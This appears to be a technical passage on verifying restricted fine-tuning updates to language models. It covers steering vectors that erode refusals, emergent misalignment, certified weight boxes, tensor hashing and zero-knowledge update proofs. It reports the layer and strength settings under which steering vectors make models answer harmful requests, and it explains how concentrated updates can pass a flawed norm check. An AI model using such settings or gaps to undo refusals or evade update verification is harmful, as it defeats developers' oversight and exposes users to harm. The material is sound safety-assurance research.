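To find out when the effect spreads, Cao and colleagues trained models on insecure code and measured the resulting shift in the residual stream. They then added the average shift to the original model without changing its weights. They applied these vectors only to the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply, so the vectors were slightly more limited than permanent bias terms. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

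| Model | Original | After training on insecure code | Original with steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

In all four models, the vectors did more damage than the training they came from. Vectors derived from training on secure code produced no harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B, so the result doesn't extend to every vector of this kind. But the model trained on secure code answered 9.9% of the harmful requests, so even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

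The outcome depended heavily on strength. In Qwen3.5-27B, raising it from 1 to 2.5 on the study's scale increased the harmful share from 0.3% to 37%. At a strength of 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so the harmful share was zero. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this failure.

The choice of layers mattered too. With the strength fixed, vectors in layers 22 to 25 gave 34%, those in layers 21 to 24 gave 14%, and those in layers 24 and 25 alone gave 0.3%. Cao and colleagues take the last figure to mean that adding vectors in higher layers doesn't cause the problem, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, so layers 24 and 25 are in the lower half, and this test changed only two layers while the others changed four or five. Layers 22 to 25 also gave only 23% at the same strength in the main comparison, so differences of ten points may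 mean little.

Cao and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, so these rates measure the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues distinguish this from emergent misalignment, the original finding, because a misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for help with a crime while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. The rates are therefore good evidence that a few vectors can undo refusals in several models, but weaker evidence about harmful answers to innocent questions.

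### Why restricted updates can still forget less

Restricted updates may also protect a model's earlier abilities. Morris and colleagues cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) as finding that low-rank updates can preserve more of what the original model knew. LoRA also learned less of the new task, which, as with the object detectors, may partly explain why it forgot less.

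More recent work focuses more on the kind of training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) relates forgetting to the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because the model learns from its own answers.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its own words 30% of the time and in a textbook's words one time in 10,000. Reinforcement learning can make the model always correct by raising the probability of the first kind of answer from 0.3 to 1, which gives a KL(q‖p) of ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2. Supervised training on the textbook has to raise the probability of the second kind from 0.0001 to 1, which gives a KL(q‖p) of about 9.2. Both models now get the problem right, but the one trained on the textbook has moved much further from the tested model.

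On this account, restricting the parameters reduces forgetting only if it keeps the divergence small. The choice of weights also affects how well the model learns the new task. When Zhu and colleagues limited reinforcement learning to the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, the model did markedly worse. Training small weights outside those directions closely followed the run that trained all the weights. But TinyLoRA works entirely along the strongest directions and still comes close to full training, so training along them doesn't always make learning worse.

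The evidence on forgetting and on misalignment is compatible because it concerns different behaviour on different inputs. Tests of forgetting measure whether a model can still do what it could do before, while tests of misalignment measure what it tends to do. A model can keep all its skills and still lose its tendency to refuse. A small divergence on the new task is also weak evidence that behaviour on other prompts has changed little. For example, an update for a coding assistant might barely change its replies to coding requests but greatly change its replies to medical questions.

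If this explanation is right, limiting the divergence outside the training task should reduce the misalignment. According to Cao and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) have tried this by adding a KL penalty to training to find narrow solutions that avoid the broad effect. For the coding assistant, the envelope should therefore also cover open-ended questions unrelated to code, with their own tolerance and a grader that checks for coherence as well as harm. This test is needed even if the update is low-rank or changes only a few weights.

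## Computing a safe region and staying inside it

Proving a bound on the effect of bias, sparse or low-rank updates in early layers requires tracking the change through every later layer. One approach multiplies the maximum amplification of each later layer, which gives extremely large bounds for language models. Another computes in advance a region of parameter values that all meet a stated requirement, then moves any proposed update that falls outside the region back into it. So far, safe regions have given useful guarantees for small image networks and for a final layer on top of a frozen model.

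### Multiplying the amplification of each layer

A function has a Lipschitz bound of L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For a matrix, the smallest such L is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply. If a developer adds a bias vector b after layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B, the stream after layer 28 therefore changes by at most

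‖b‖ × L₂ × L₃ × … × L₂₈

where L₂ is the bound for layer 2, and so on. The same product limits the effect of changing a weight matrix in layer 1, with the largest change in that layer's output in place of ‖b‖. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, describe the general rule: a network's sensitivity to the weights in its first part depends on how much the rest of the network amplifies.

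The product grows quickly because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose a layer computes x + f(x), where f never amplifies a change. The sum can still double the change, because f(x) may move in the same direction as x. With a factor of 2 for each of the 27 later layers, the product is 2²⁷, or about 134 million. But a factor of 2 is too low for a transformer layer, which makes two such additions. A factor of 4 per layer gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

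For a bias added after layer 28, the longest vector certified to keep every logit within 0.1 of its old value was about 1/8,000 as long as the shortest stream vector at that point. With a factor of 2 per layer, the limit after layer 1 would be about a trillionth of that stream vector's length. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have a precision of roughly one part in ten million, so the updates the certificate covers would usually leave the stream unchanged.

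The bound is this loose because it assumes that every layer receives the change in the direction that layer amplifies most. For example, one layer might double the first entry of a vector and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged. Computing the exact amplification of the whole network would avoid this problem but is computationally hard, so researchers use looser upper bounds.

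### Attention and the cost of small bounds

Attention makes the calculation harder. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this matters little in practice, because a model has a finite set of possible inputs and bounds exist for inputs of limited length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the normalisation before attention keeps its input vectors within a known length. But normalisation divides by the length of the stream vector, so it can greatly amplify a change when that vector is short.

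The bound also depends on how much text the model is reading. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), attention's Lipschitz constant (the smallest valid bound) grows with the number of tokens n, in proportion to √n at worst and at least as fast as n^(1/4) on real data. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would then multiply it by at least about 3.2 on real data and by up to 10 in the worst case. If the bound for each of 27 layers rose by a factor of 3.2, their product would rise by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³. An envelope that covers long conversations would therefore have a much weaker guarantee than one that covers only short questions.

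A developer could instead train a model from the start to have a small bound. Newhouse and colleagues did this by limiting how much each weight matrix could amplify, and enforcing the limit after every training step. They also removed the normalisation layers, rescaled attention and changed how each layer adds to the stream. In a network with N such additions, each one computes

x ← ((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) f(x)

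This is a weighted average, so it cannot amplify a change unless f does. The table gives their results for transformers with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Training | Proven bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 39.4% |
| Tightest limit on the matrices | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
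| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched ordinary training, though it needed four times as many tokens. In practice it stayed far from its worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues note that the bound grows rapidly with depth unless they hold the matrices to the tightest limit. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare did well with a bound below 2, so the main difficulty may be scaling up. The method requires a new architecture and new training, so it doesn't help a developer who already has Qwen2.5-7B.

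### What makes an update safe

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose a requirement, take a sample of inputs, and look for a range for each weight within which the requirement always holds. This method does not need a single amplification factor for all inputs.

Let θ be the parameters of the tested model, D′ the data for the update, and M(θ, D′) the change that training produces. Let φ be a score for the model's answer to an input x with correct answer y, where lower is better. An update method is δ-safe if

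E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every D′

Here E is the average over the inputs the requirement covers. The condition must hold for every D′, including data an attacker has chosen. It does not require the model to learn anything from D′, so a method that never changes the model is δ-safe if the tested model already meets the limit.

A safe region, which the paper calls a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of parameter values that contains θ and in which every point satisfies the same limit. A developer can make any training method δ-safe by projecting its result onto the region, which means moving it to the nearest point there.

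The simplest region is a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each weight. For example, a model with weights (2, −1) and a single input (1, 1) has a score of 2 − 1 = 1, and the score must be at least 0.2. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so every model in the box meets the requirement.

Suppose a training step then produces the update (−0.9, −0.3). The weights would become (1.1, −1.3) and the score −0.2, which breaks the requirement. Projection onto a box only requires clamping, which moves any value outside its range to the nearest end and leaves the others unchanged. Clamping changes the update to (−0.4, −0.3), which gives weights of (1.6, −1.3) and a score of 0.3. In practice, the software clamps during training so that later steps can optimise within the box.

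Clamping also blocks some harmless updates. The update (−0.9, 0.5) would give a score of 0.6, but clamping shortens it to (−0.4, 0.4). A box limits each weight separately, so it cannot let one weight fall further when the other rises. A box with limits of 0.7 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second also guarantees a score of at least 0.2, and it leaves more room for an update that mainly changes the first weight. The method also allows zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can represent some trade-offs between weights, but the experiments use boxes.

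### Following ranges through the layers

In a network with several layers, the weights in one layer affect the inputs to the next. Interval propagation deals with this by computing, for one input at a time, the lowest and highest value each unit could have anywhere in the box.

Suppose a weight lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and the value it multiplies lies between 0.9 and 1.1. *HINT* (2024), a paper on training ranges of weights, gives the exact rule, which is to multiply the endpoints in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results, here 1.44 and 2.64. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster rule that applies ordinary matrix multiplication to the middle and half-width of each range. Here it gives 1.36 to 2.64, which is slightly wider but still contains every possible product. Adding the ranges of all the products gives the range of the unit's total. If the unit's nonlinear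 function never decreases, as with ReLU, applying it to both endpoints gives the range of the unit's output. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

At the output, the worst case for a classifier combines the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct answer scores between 3.1 and 4.0 and the only other answer scores between 1.2 and 2.9, every model in the box gets that input right. If the other answer's range reaches 3.3, the method counts the input as an error, even though every model in the box may get it right. The certified accuracy on the sample is the share of inputs that pass this check.

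Interval arithmetic produces ranges that are too wide because it ignores how uncertain values depend on each other. Suppose a unit's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and a later layer subtracts it from itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

The effect is large in a wide network. Suppose every input to a matrix with 3,584 columns is uncertain by ±r and the weights are all about 0.02 in size. Interval arithmetic makes each output uncertain by ±72r, because it allows for all 3,584 errors pushing in the same direction. Independent errors of that size would typically change the output by about 1.2r. For the 28 bias vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, the ranges could therefore grow within a few layers to include nearly every value that normalisation allows, leaving a certificate that guarantees almost nothing. A smaller complication is that Qwen's nonlinear function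 dips below zero before it rises, so the values at an interval's endpoints do not always give the full range, and the software has to include the lowest point as well.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Ranges on early weights widen the output range most, so the method must keep them very narrow to meet the requirement. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be effectively frozen while the last ones can still change. A developer who asked for a safe region for all the weights could then get something close to a final-layer update.

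### Searching for a large box

A box that contains only the tested model is always safe if the model meets the limit, but it allows no learning. The search therefore looks for the largest box that still meets the requirement on the sample. It balances the two aims in a single formula:

size of box + λ × (δ − worst-case average score)

The software uses a primal-dual method, which alternates between adjusting the sides of the box to increase the total and adjusting λ, which sets the penalty for exceeding the limit δ. When the worst-case score is above δ, λ rises and the box shrinks. When the score is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow.

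The search uses soft accuracy, the average probability of the correct answer, because gradients cannot guide it directly towards higher actual accuracy, which jumps when an answer changes from right to wrong. The last steps of the search may leave the box slightly too large, so a separate final calculation produces the certificate using actual accuracy.

The largest box is often not the most useful. In an example that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search allowed the best learning of a second task. The search had apparently widened the box for weights that hardly affected the output and kept the important ones nearly fixed. The software therefore saves boxes during the search, and later training can use the one nearest to its proposed update or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

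Freezing some of the weights can also allow more learning when the developer knows which ones the update will need. In one test, a small network first learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits. With an ordinary box, it then reached an accuracy of 0.20 on a second pair. When the researchers used a small sample of the second task to choose which weights to free, and froze 82.5% of them, accuracy rose to 0.73. Freezing 95% reduced it to 0.07 or less. Without data from the second task, the best result was 0.39. These figures are averages of 15 runs that varied widely, and 82.5% was the best of seven proportions tried.

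### The finite-sample margin

The requirement concerns an average over all relevant inputs, but the calculation uses a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin to add:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

Here N is the number of independent samples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.015. If the certified accuracy on the sample is 92%, the developer can guarantee an average accuracy of about 90.5% on inputs from the same source.

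A single fresh sample covers every update in the box. For each input, interval propagation produces one number, the worst score that any model in the box could get. The average of these numbers does not depend on which update the developer later chooses, so it needs only one margin for sampling error. The guarantee holds for any update in the box, even one chosen by somebody who has seen the sample. An ordinary test covers only the model it measures, and its result becomes biased if the developer tries many updates and keeps the one that scores best.

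This argument requires the developer to fix the box before looking at the sample. Otherwise the search may fit the box to those particular examples. In an extreme case, it could use a single example and find an enormous box in which every model gets it right. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn about this and call for data held out from training. However, their published algorithm uses the same data set for the initial training and the search. Its description doesn't mention a fresh sample for the final certificate, so it does not establish that the reported certificates meet this requirement.

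They also state no correction for choosing among several boxes. A developer who wants all the certificates to hold at once can divide β by the number of boxes. In one experiment, the search ran for 200 steps and saved a box every 20, giving about ten boxes. Dividing β by ten raises the margin for 10,000 samples from 0.015 to 0.019, and dividing it by 100 for 100 boxes would raise the margin to 0.021. Correcting for the choice therefore adds little to the margin, but no such adjustment makes up for reusing the training data.

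The margin matters more when the tolerance is small. The envelope for the coding assistant allows compliance with up to 1% of harmful requests in each category. A margin of 0.015 exceeds that limit even if the worst-case count on the sample is zero. For yes-or-no scores, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound when failures are rare. If none of 10,000 sampled requests could fail anywhere in the box, the developer could claim a failure rate below 0.05% with 99% confidence.

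Another obstacle is computing the score. Interval propagation gives ranges for logits, not for a grader's score on a reply the model hasn't written yet. A developer could certify a narrower property, such as that the first token of a stored refusal remains the most likely one. That wouldn't rule out a reply that starts with an apology and then complies with the request.

The score could also be a distance from the tested model's predictions, such as KL divergence. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the developer would have to cap it before applying the margin.

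### Small networks and linear layers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of image and two kinds of text. They plot the certified and measured accuracies but don't list most of the values. The experimental set-ups still show how far the method has progressed.

For handwritten digits, the network had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, followed by a fully connected layer. The convolutional layers had eight channels each and only about 1,800 parameters in total. The network learned five pairs of digits one after another, and the box included the parameters of every layer. After each pair, the software computed a new box and kept only its overlap with the earlier ones, so the guarantee covered all the digits learned so far. The overlap can only shrink, and training stops if it becomes empty.

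When the network was given the pair an image came from, it learned new digits and still recognised old ones under all the methods. But average accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew when it had to choose among all the digits seen so far. Safe regions performed about as well as the alternatives in this harder test and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

Keeping old data allowed more learning, because the software could compute a new box around the updated weights. In the hardest setting, storing 15,000 examples gave better results than A-GEM, another method that reuses old data. Each new box used 200 stored examples per task. A certificate based on only 200 examples would have a margin of about 0.11 at 99% confidence, enough to reduce a certified 90% to 79%.

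For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the researchers used ResNet18, an image model with 18 layers. After the network had learned the first task, they changed only what they call the final linear layer. Their appendix instead describes this part as a small fully connected network on top of ResNet18's outputs. On either description, the box did not cover ResNet18 itself.

The text experiments also updated only a linear layer. A language model such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turned each text into a fixed vector, and a linear classifier used the vector to decide whether the text was hate speech. The researchers trained the classifier on one data set, computed boxes that preserved its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), and then trained it on five other data sets. In a similar test, they trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of English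 text and then adapted it to other languages.

The guarantees on the original task were often substantial, but accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with ordinary training. In some of the hate-speech tests, the updated classifiers did better than the comparison. However, the tests covered five language models, and the comparison used only one of them, M2-BERT. Better results with the other four may come from the language model rather than the method.

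With one linear layer, interval propagation is exact for any single input. Each logit has its own row of weights, so a single model in the box can give the correct answer its lowest possible score and every other answer its highest. The bound on the average is still somewhat loose, because the worst weights for one input may be harmless for another. The frozen language model can be any size, since the proof doesn't have to propagate intervals through it.

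For the same reason, these experiments provide little evidence about updates deeper in a language model. The closed-form bound on the output matrix already covers a linear layer and holds for every input. A safe region also allows large logit changes, as long as a chosen score stays acceptable on average. No test generated text, measured refusals or changed a parameter inside a transformer.

Computing the boxes was reasonably fast. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to find the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds. Storing a box requires two numbers for each weight that can change. For the output matrix of Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 1.1 billion extra numbers, though the developer needs them only during training and when checking the result.

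### Intervals and penalties

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced the idea of training inside a box, with a method called InterContiNet. InterContiNet stores a centre and a radius for every weight. For each new task, it first trains the centres with the radii fixed, then adjusts the radii to obtain a range that preserves accuracy. The ranges for later tasks must lie inside the earlier ones.

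InterContiNet looks for a range that works, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. They found that InterContiNet's ranges often collapsed, leaving the network almost unable to learn. They also point out that its published experiments used learning rates from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000, which suggests that the training is very hard to control. In their timing test on two pairs of digits, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, 52 of them to find the ranges. InterContiNet also doesn't account for the difference between a sample and the full set of inputs.

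*HINT* is meant to improve on InterContiNet by having a second network generate the ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not consider its guarantees sound, because nothing strictly limits how updates to the second network change the ranges, so they left it out of their comparison.

Most developers use penalties instead of boxes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a cost for moving each weight away from its old value:

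(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ δᵢ²

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, Fᵢ is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the penalty is the approximation to KL divergence for small changes, so EWC most heavily penalises changes to the weights that most affect the model's predictions.

A penalty discourages drift but does not limit it. If moving a weight by δ improves the result on the new task by 10δ and the penalty is 5δ², training settles at δ = 1. If different data raise the improvement to 100δ, training settles at δ = 10. A box with a half-width of 0.4 would stop both updates at 0.4. EWC also relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate as the weights move further.

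A KL penalty compares the predictions of the two models directly, so it does not depend on that approximation. But it only covers the prompts used in training, and a strong enough reward can outweigh it. A large advantage of penalties is that developers can use them on every layer of a large language model. They are a sensible way to reduce drift, but they do not replace testing the updated model.

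### Proving that two models agree

Once an update exists, the developer can use differential verification to try to prove a limit on how much the updated model's behaviour differs from the tested model's. The proof applies only to that update, but it covers every input in a specified range, whereas a safe region covers many possible updates and limits only the average difference over inputs.

Analysing the two networks separately gives a loose bound on how much their outputs differ. Suppose the tested model multiplies an input by 2, the updated model multiplies it by 2.1, and the input lies between −1 and 1. The first output lies between −2 and 2 and the second between −2.1 and 2.1. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 4.1. But the difference is 0.1 times the input, so it cannot exceed 0.1.

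*ReluDiff* (2020) uses this idea by pairing each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and tracking the difference between them through both networks. If the networks are identical, the difference is zero at every step. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) added tighter estimates of how a ReLU unit changes the difference, which made the method much more accurate and several orders of magnitude faster. One purpose was to check whether a compressed network still behaves like the original. Checking a restricted update is a similar problem, because most of the paired weights are identical.

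*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) introduced another tool, VeryDiff, which can check whether two networks' outputs differ by more than a set amount or whether both networks choose the same top answer. On one group of handwritten-digit classifiers, it proved about 35 times as many cases as Marabou, a general-purpose verification program. Another general-purpose program, α,β-CROWN, was sometimes better at finding inputs on which the networks disagreed.

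These results concern networks far simpler than Qwen2.5-7B. NeuroDiff handles feed-forward ReLU networks, which have no attention. In attention, an update can change the queries, keys and values at the same time, and the differences multiply. Text also makes it hard to choose a useful range of inputs. Changing one word replaces an entire embedding vector, so a range wide enough to include two different prompts also includes a vast number of vectors that correspond to no text, and a proof would have to cover those too.

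## Checking which parameters changed

A safe region, or a bound on the output matrix, applies only if the update changed only the permitted parameters. A developer who has the weights from before and after the update can check this in a few minutes. An outsider who can't see the weights needs a cryptographic proof or must rely on the model's answers, which are weak evidence about individual parameters.

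### Hashing every tensor

Model files store parameters in named arrays called tensors. Qwen2.5-7B has 339 of them: twelve in each of its 28 layers, plus the embedding matrix, the gains of the final normalisation and the output matrix. The check has five steps:

1. Before the update, list the tensors that may change, including any that the update will add.
2. Compute a hash of every tensor in the tested model, along with its name, shape and number format.
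3. Sign both lists.
4. After the update, recompute the hashes from the copy that the servers load.
5. Compare. Every tensor outside the permitted list must have its old hash, and none may be missing or new.

The hash function SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit gives an unrelated number, and nobody has found two different inputs that give the same number. Two tensors with the same hash are therefore identical for all practical purposes. Hashing the 15 GB of weights in Qwen2.5-7B takes about 15 seconds at a gigabyte per second.

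Hashes don't show how much a tensor changed, so for the permitted tensors the developer subtracts the old values from the new ones and compares the result with the envelope. Depending on the restriction, the developer checks the length of each of the 28 added vectors, the number of changed weights or the rank of the difference.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose a model has four tensors, A to D. The developer hashes each tensor, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two combined hashes to get the root. Any change to a tensor changes the root, so one signature on the root covers the whole model. To show somebody that C belongs to the signed model, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, which are enough to recompute the root. With 339 tensors this takes at most nine extra hashes, or 288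 bytes, and the other tensors stay private.

### What a signature covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing models, in which one digital signature covers a list of every file in a bundle and its hash. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, the tokenizer and datasets. Developers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the service records each signing event in an append-only public log, so a developer who watches the log can notice a signature that somebody else made in their name.

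This format hashes files, and a file usually holds many tensors. Alibaba distributes the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in four files. If an update changes one bias, comparing the two signed lists shows which file differs, but not which tensor. Saving the same tensors in five files would change the file hashes without changing any parameter. The developer can deal with both problems by adding the list of tensor hashes to the bundle as another file.

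A valid signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the files are safe or that a server has loaded them.

### False alarms and hidden changes

Servers often hold weights in a different form from the signed files. The software may join the query, key and value matrices into one, split a matrix across several GPUs, or quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits). Each of these changes the hashes.

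Quantisation can also change the stored values of weights that the update did not change. A simple method divides a group of weights by a common scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 127, and rounds the results. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 1.27) have a scale of 0.01 and are stored as (50, 30, 127). If an update raises only the third weight, to 2.54, the scale doubles and the stored integers become (25, 15, 127). The first two integers change even though their weights did not, while the third stays at 127.

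The developer should therefore compare the two models in their original format, then repeat the conversion on the approved weights and check that the result matches the served copy. This works only if the conversion gives identical output every time.

Merging a LoRA adapter into a matrix changes that matrix's hash, and subtracting the adapter later may not restore the original hash. In bf16, values are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128 and 1 apart between 128 and 256. Adding 1 to 127.5 gives 128.5, which rounds to 128, and subtracting 1 then gives 127 instead of the original 127.5. A developer who wants the tested model back should reload the signed file.

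Weights that the developer believes are frozen can also change. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the developer freezes a tensor by setting its gradient to zero but leaves it in the optimiser, the decay continues. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million. After 1,000 steps the 32-bit training copy has shrunk by 0.1%, which is too little to change any bf16 value, so the released tensor's hash stays the same. After 5,000 steps it has shrunk by 0.5%, which is enough to change every non-zero bf16 value.

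Batch normalisation, which Qwen2.5-7B doesn't use, causes a similar problem in image networks. It keeps running averages of each unit's mean and variance, and in training mode the software updates them with every batch, even if all the weights are frozen. A common setting replaces 10% of the old average each time, so after 20 batches only 12% of the original remains. If the hypothetical fracture program uses batch normalisation, retraining its final layer on images from a new scanner could change the averages in its earlier layers. Software usually stores these averages separately from the trainable parameters, so the hashes have to cover the model's whole saved state.

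Some changes affect a model's behaviour without changing any parameters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In a model service the researchers monitored, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a change to the tokenizer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report that bugs in Anthropic's serving system went unnoticed for weeks in 2025 and at their peak degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

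The signed bundle should therefore include the tokenizer, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. It should also record the version of the serving software and any steering vectors it adds. Some of these settings exist only on the server, so the developer has to export them to a file before signing.

### Proofs for someone who cannot see the weights

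A customer or regulator may have no right to inspect the weights. If a supplier promises a low-rank update, publishing hashes of the old and new matrices doesn't prove the update is low-rank, because hashes contain no usable information about rank. Shang and Chen (2026) propose cryptographic proofs for this situation in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*.

The supplier first publishes a commitment to each version, a short string computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the commitment, and the supplier can't later claim that it refers to different weights. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed weights meet a stated condition without revealing anything else about them. Shang and Chen describe separate proofs that an update changes few weights, has low rank, or is small.

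For a sparse update, the supplier commits to a list of the changed positions and the amount of each change. To check that the list is complete, the proof multiplies each change by a random number and adds the results modulo a prime q, once for the true changes and once for the declared ones. Suppose the old weights are (5, 7, 2), the new ones are (5, 9, 3), and the supplier declares only that the second weight rose by 2. With the random vector (14, 60, 33) and q = 101, the true changes give 60 × 2 + 33 × 1 = 153, which leaves a remainder of 52. The declared change gives 60 × 2 = 120, which leaves 19, so the check fails. An undeclared change goes undetected with probability 1/q, and in practice q is about 2²⁵⁶.

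The rank proof turns the matrix of changes into a polynomial. A matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) becomes

3 + 4Y + 6X + 8XY = (1 + 2X)(3 + 4Y)

The polynomial factors in this way because the matrix has rank 1. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when its polynomial is a sum of r such products. The supplier commits to the factors, and the customer then checks the equation at a random point. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has too high a rank, the probability that the equation still holds at that point is below 2⁻²⁴³.

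The proof limits the size of a change using random vectors of +1s and −1s. It multiplies each weight's change by the matching entry and adds up the results. The total is typically about as large as the Frobenius norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The supplier proves that the totals from 40 such vectors are all below a threshold.

Shang and Chen tested the system on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, after training it with rank-8 LoRA.

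| Part of GPT-2 | Condition | Blocks | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | Rank at most 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 min |
| Fully connected matrices | Norm at most 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 min |
| Token embedding | At most 200 changed weights | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 s |
| Total | | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 min |

The timings come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography, including the polynomial commitments in the rank proof. They are better evidence of how running time grows with model size than of how long a secure version would take. Verifying one rank proof took 0.02 ms. For comparison, Shang and Chen report 3.2 ms for a proof in Groth16, a general-purpose system that relies on the kind of cryptography the prototype leaves out.

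In the test, the layers without LoRA also changed, by Frobenius norms of 0.3 to 2.9, although a LoRA update restricted to the attention matrices should not have changed them. Weight decay is one possible cause, but Shang and Chen give no explanation. None of the 73 blocks covers GPT-2's bias terms. A proof that omits bias terms would miss the kind of update that raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by about 25 points.

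### Recalculating the norm test

Shang and Chen report that the norm test rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit ε. The test's own formulas give a much lower rate. For m random vectors, the threshold is

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.40ε. The simulated attack spread its excess evenly over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so each total is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the norm, 1.5ε. A total has to be 2.93 standard deviations from zero to exceed the threshold, which happens with a probability of about 0.34%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is

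1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The test should therefore reject about 63 of the 500 updates. A rejection rate of 99.6% would need a norm of about 2.9ε. The reported result may come from a different threshold or from a mistake in the simulation.

An error in the theoretical guarantee could explain the optimism. The proof in the appendix uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a total is larger than τ, as if it bounded the probability that the total is smaller than τ. For these settings, the resulting theorem implies that an update with a norm above 1.35ε passes at most 0.5% of the time, but direct calculation gives about 96% for an update just above that size. The value δ bounds how often an update within the limit fails, so it is little guide to how often an oversized one passes.

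The test can completely miss concentrated changes. If the update changes only one weight, every total equals that change or its negative, so a change of up to 4.4ε always passes. Yu and colleagues found that removing a single super weight ruins some language models, so this gap could matter in practice.

A better test would add up the squares of the same 40 totals. If it were set to fail a compliant update 0.5% of the time, it would reject about 88% of evenly spread updates with a norm of 1.5ε, and using 100 vectors would raise this to about 99.9%. It would also reject every change of 1.5ε to a single weight. Groth16 can check the norm exactly, but producing that proof for one large matrix would take about 11 hours. The 40-vector test would take 19 seconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

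Another detail needs correcting before anyone relies on the norm proof. The formal definition limits the spectral norm, which is the greatest length a matrix can give to a vector of length 1, but the random totals measure the Frobenius norm. Adding ε to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a change with spectral norm ε and Frobenius norm 64ε. This update complies with the definition, but the test would almost certainly reject it.

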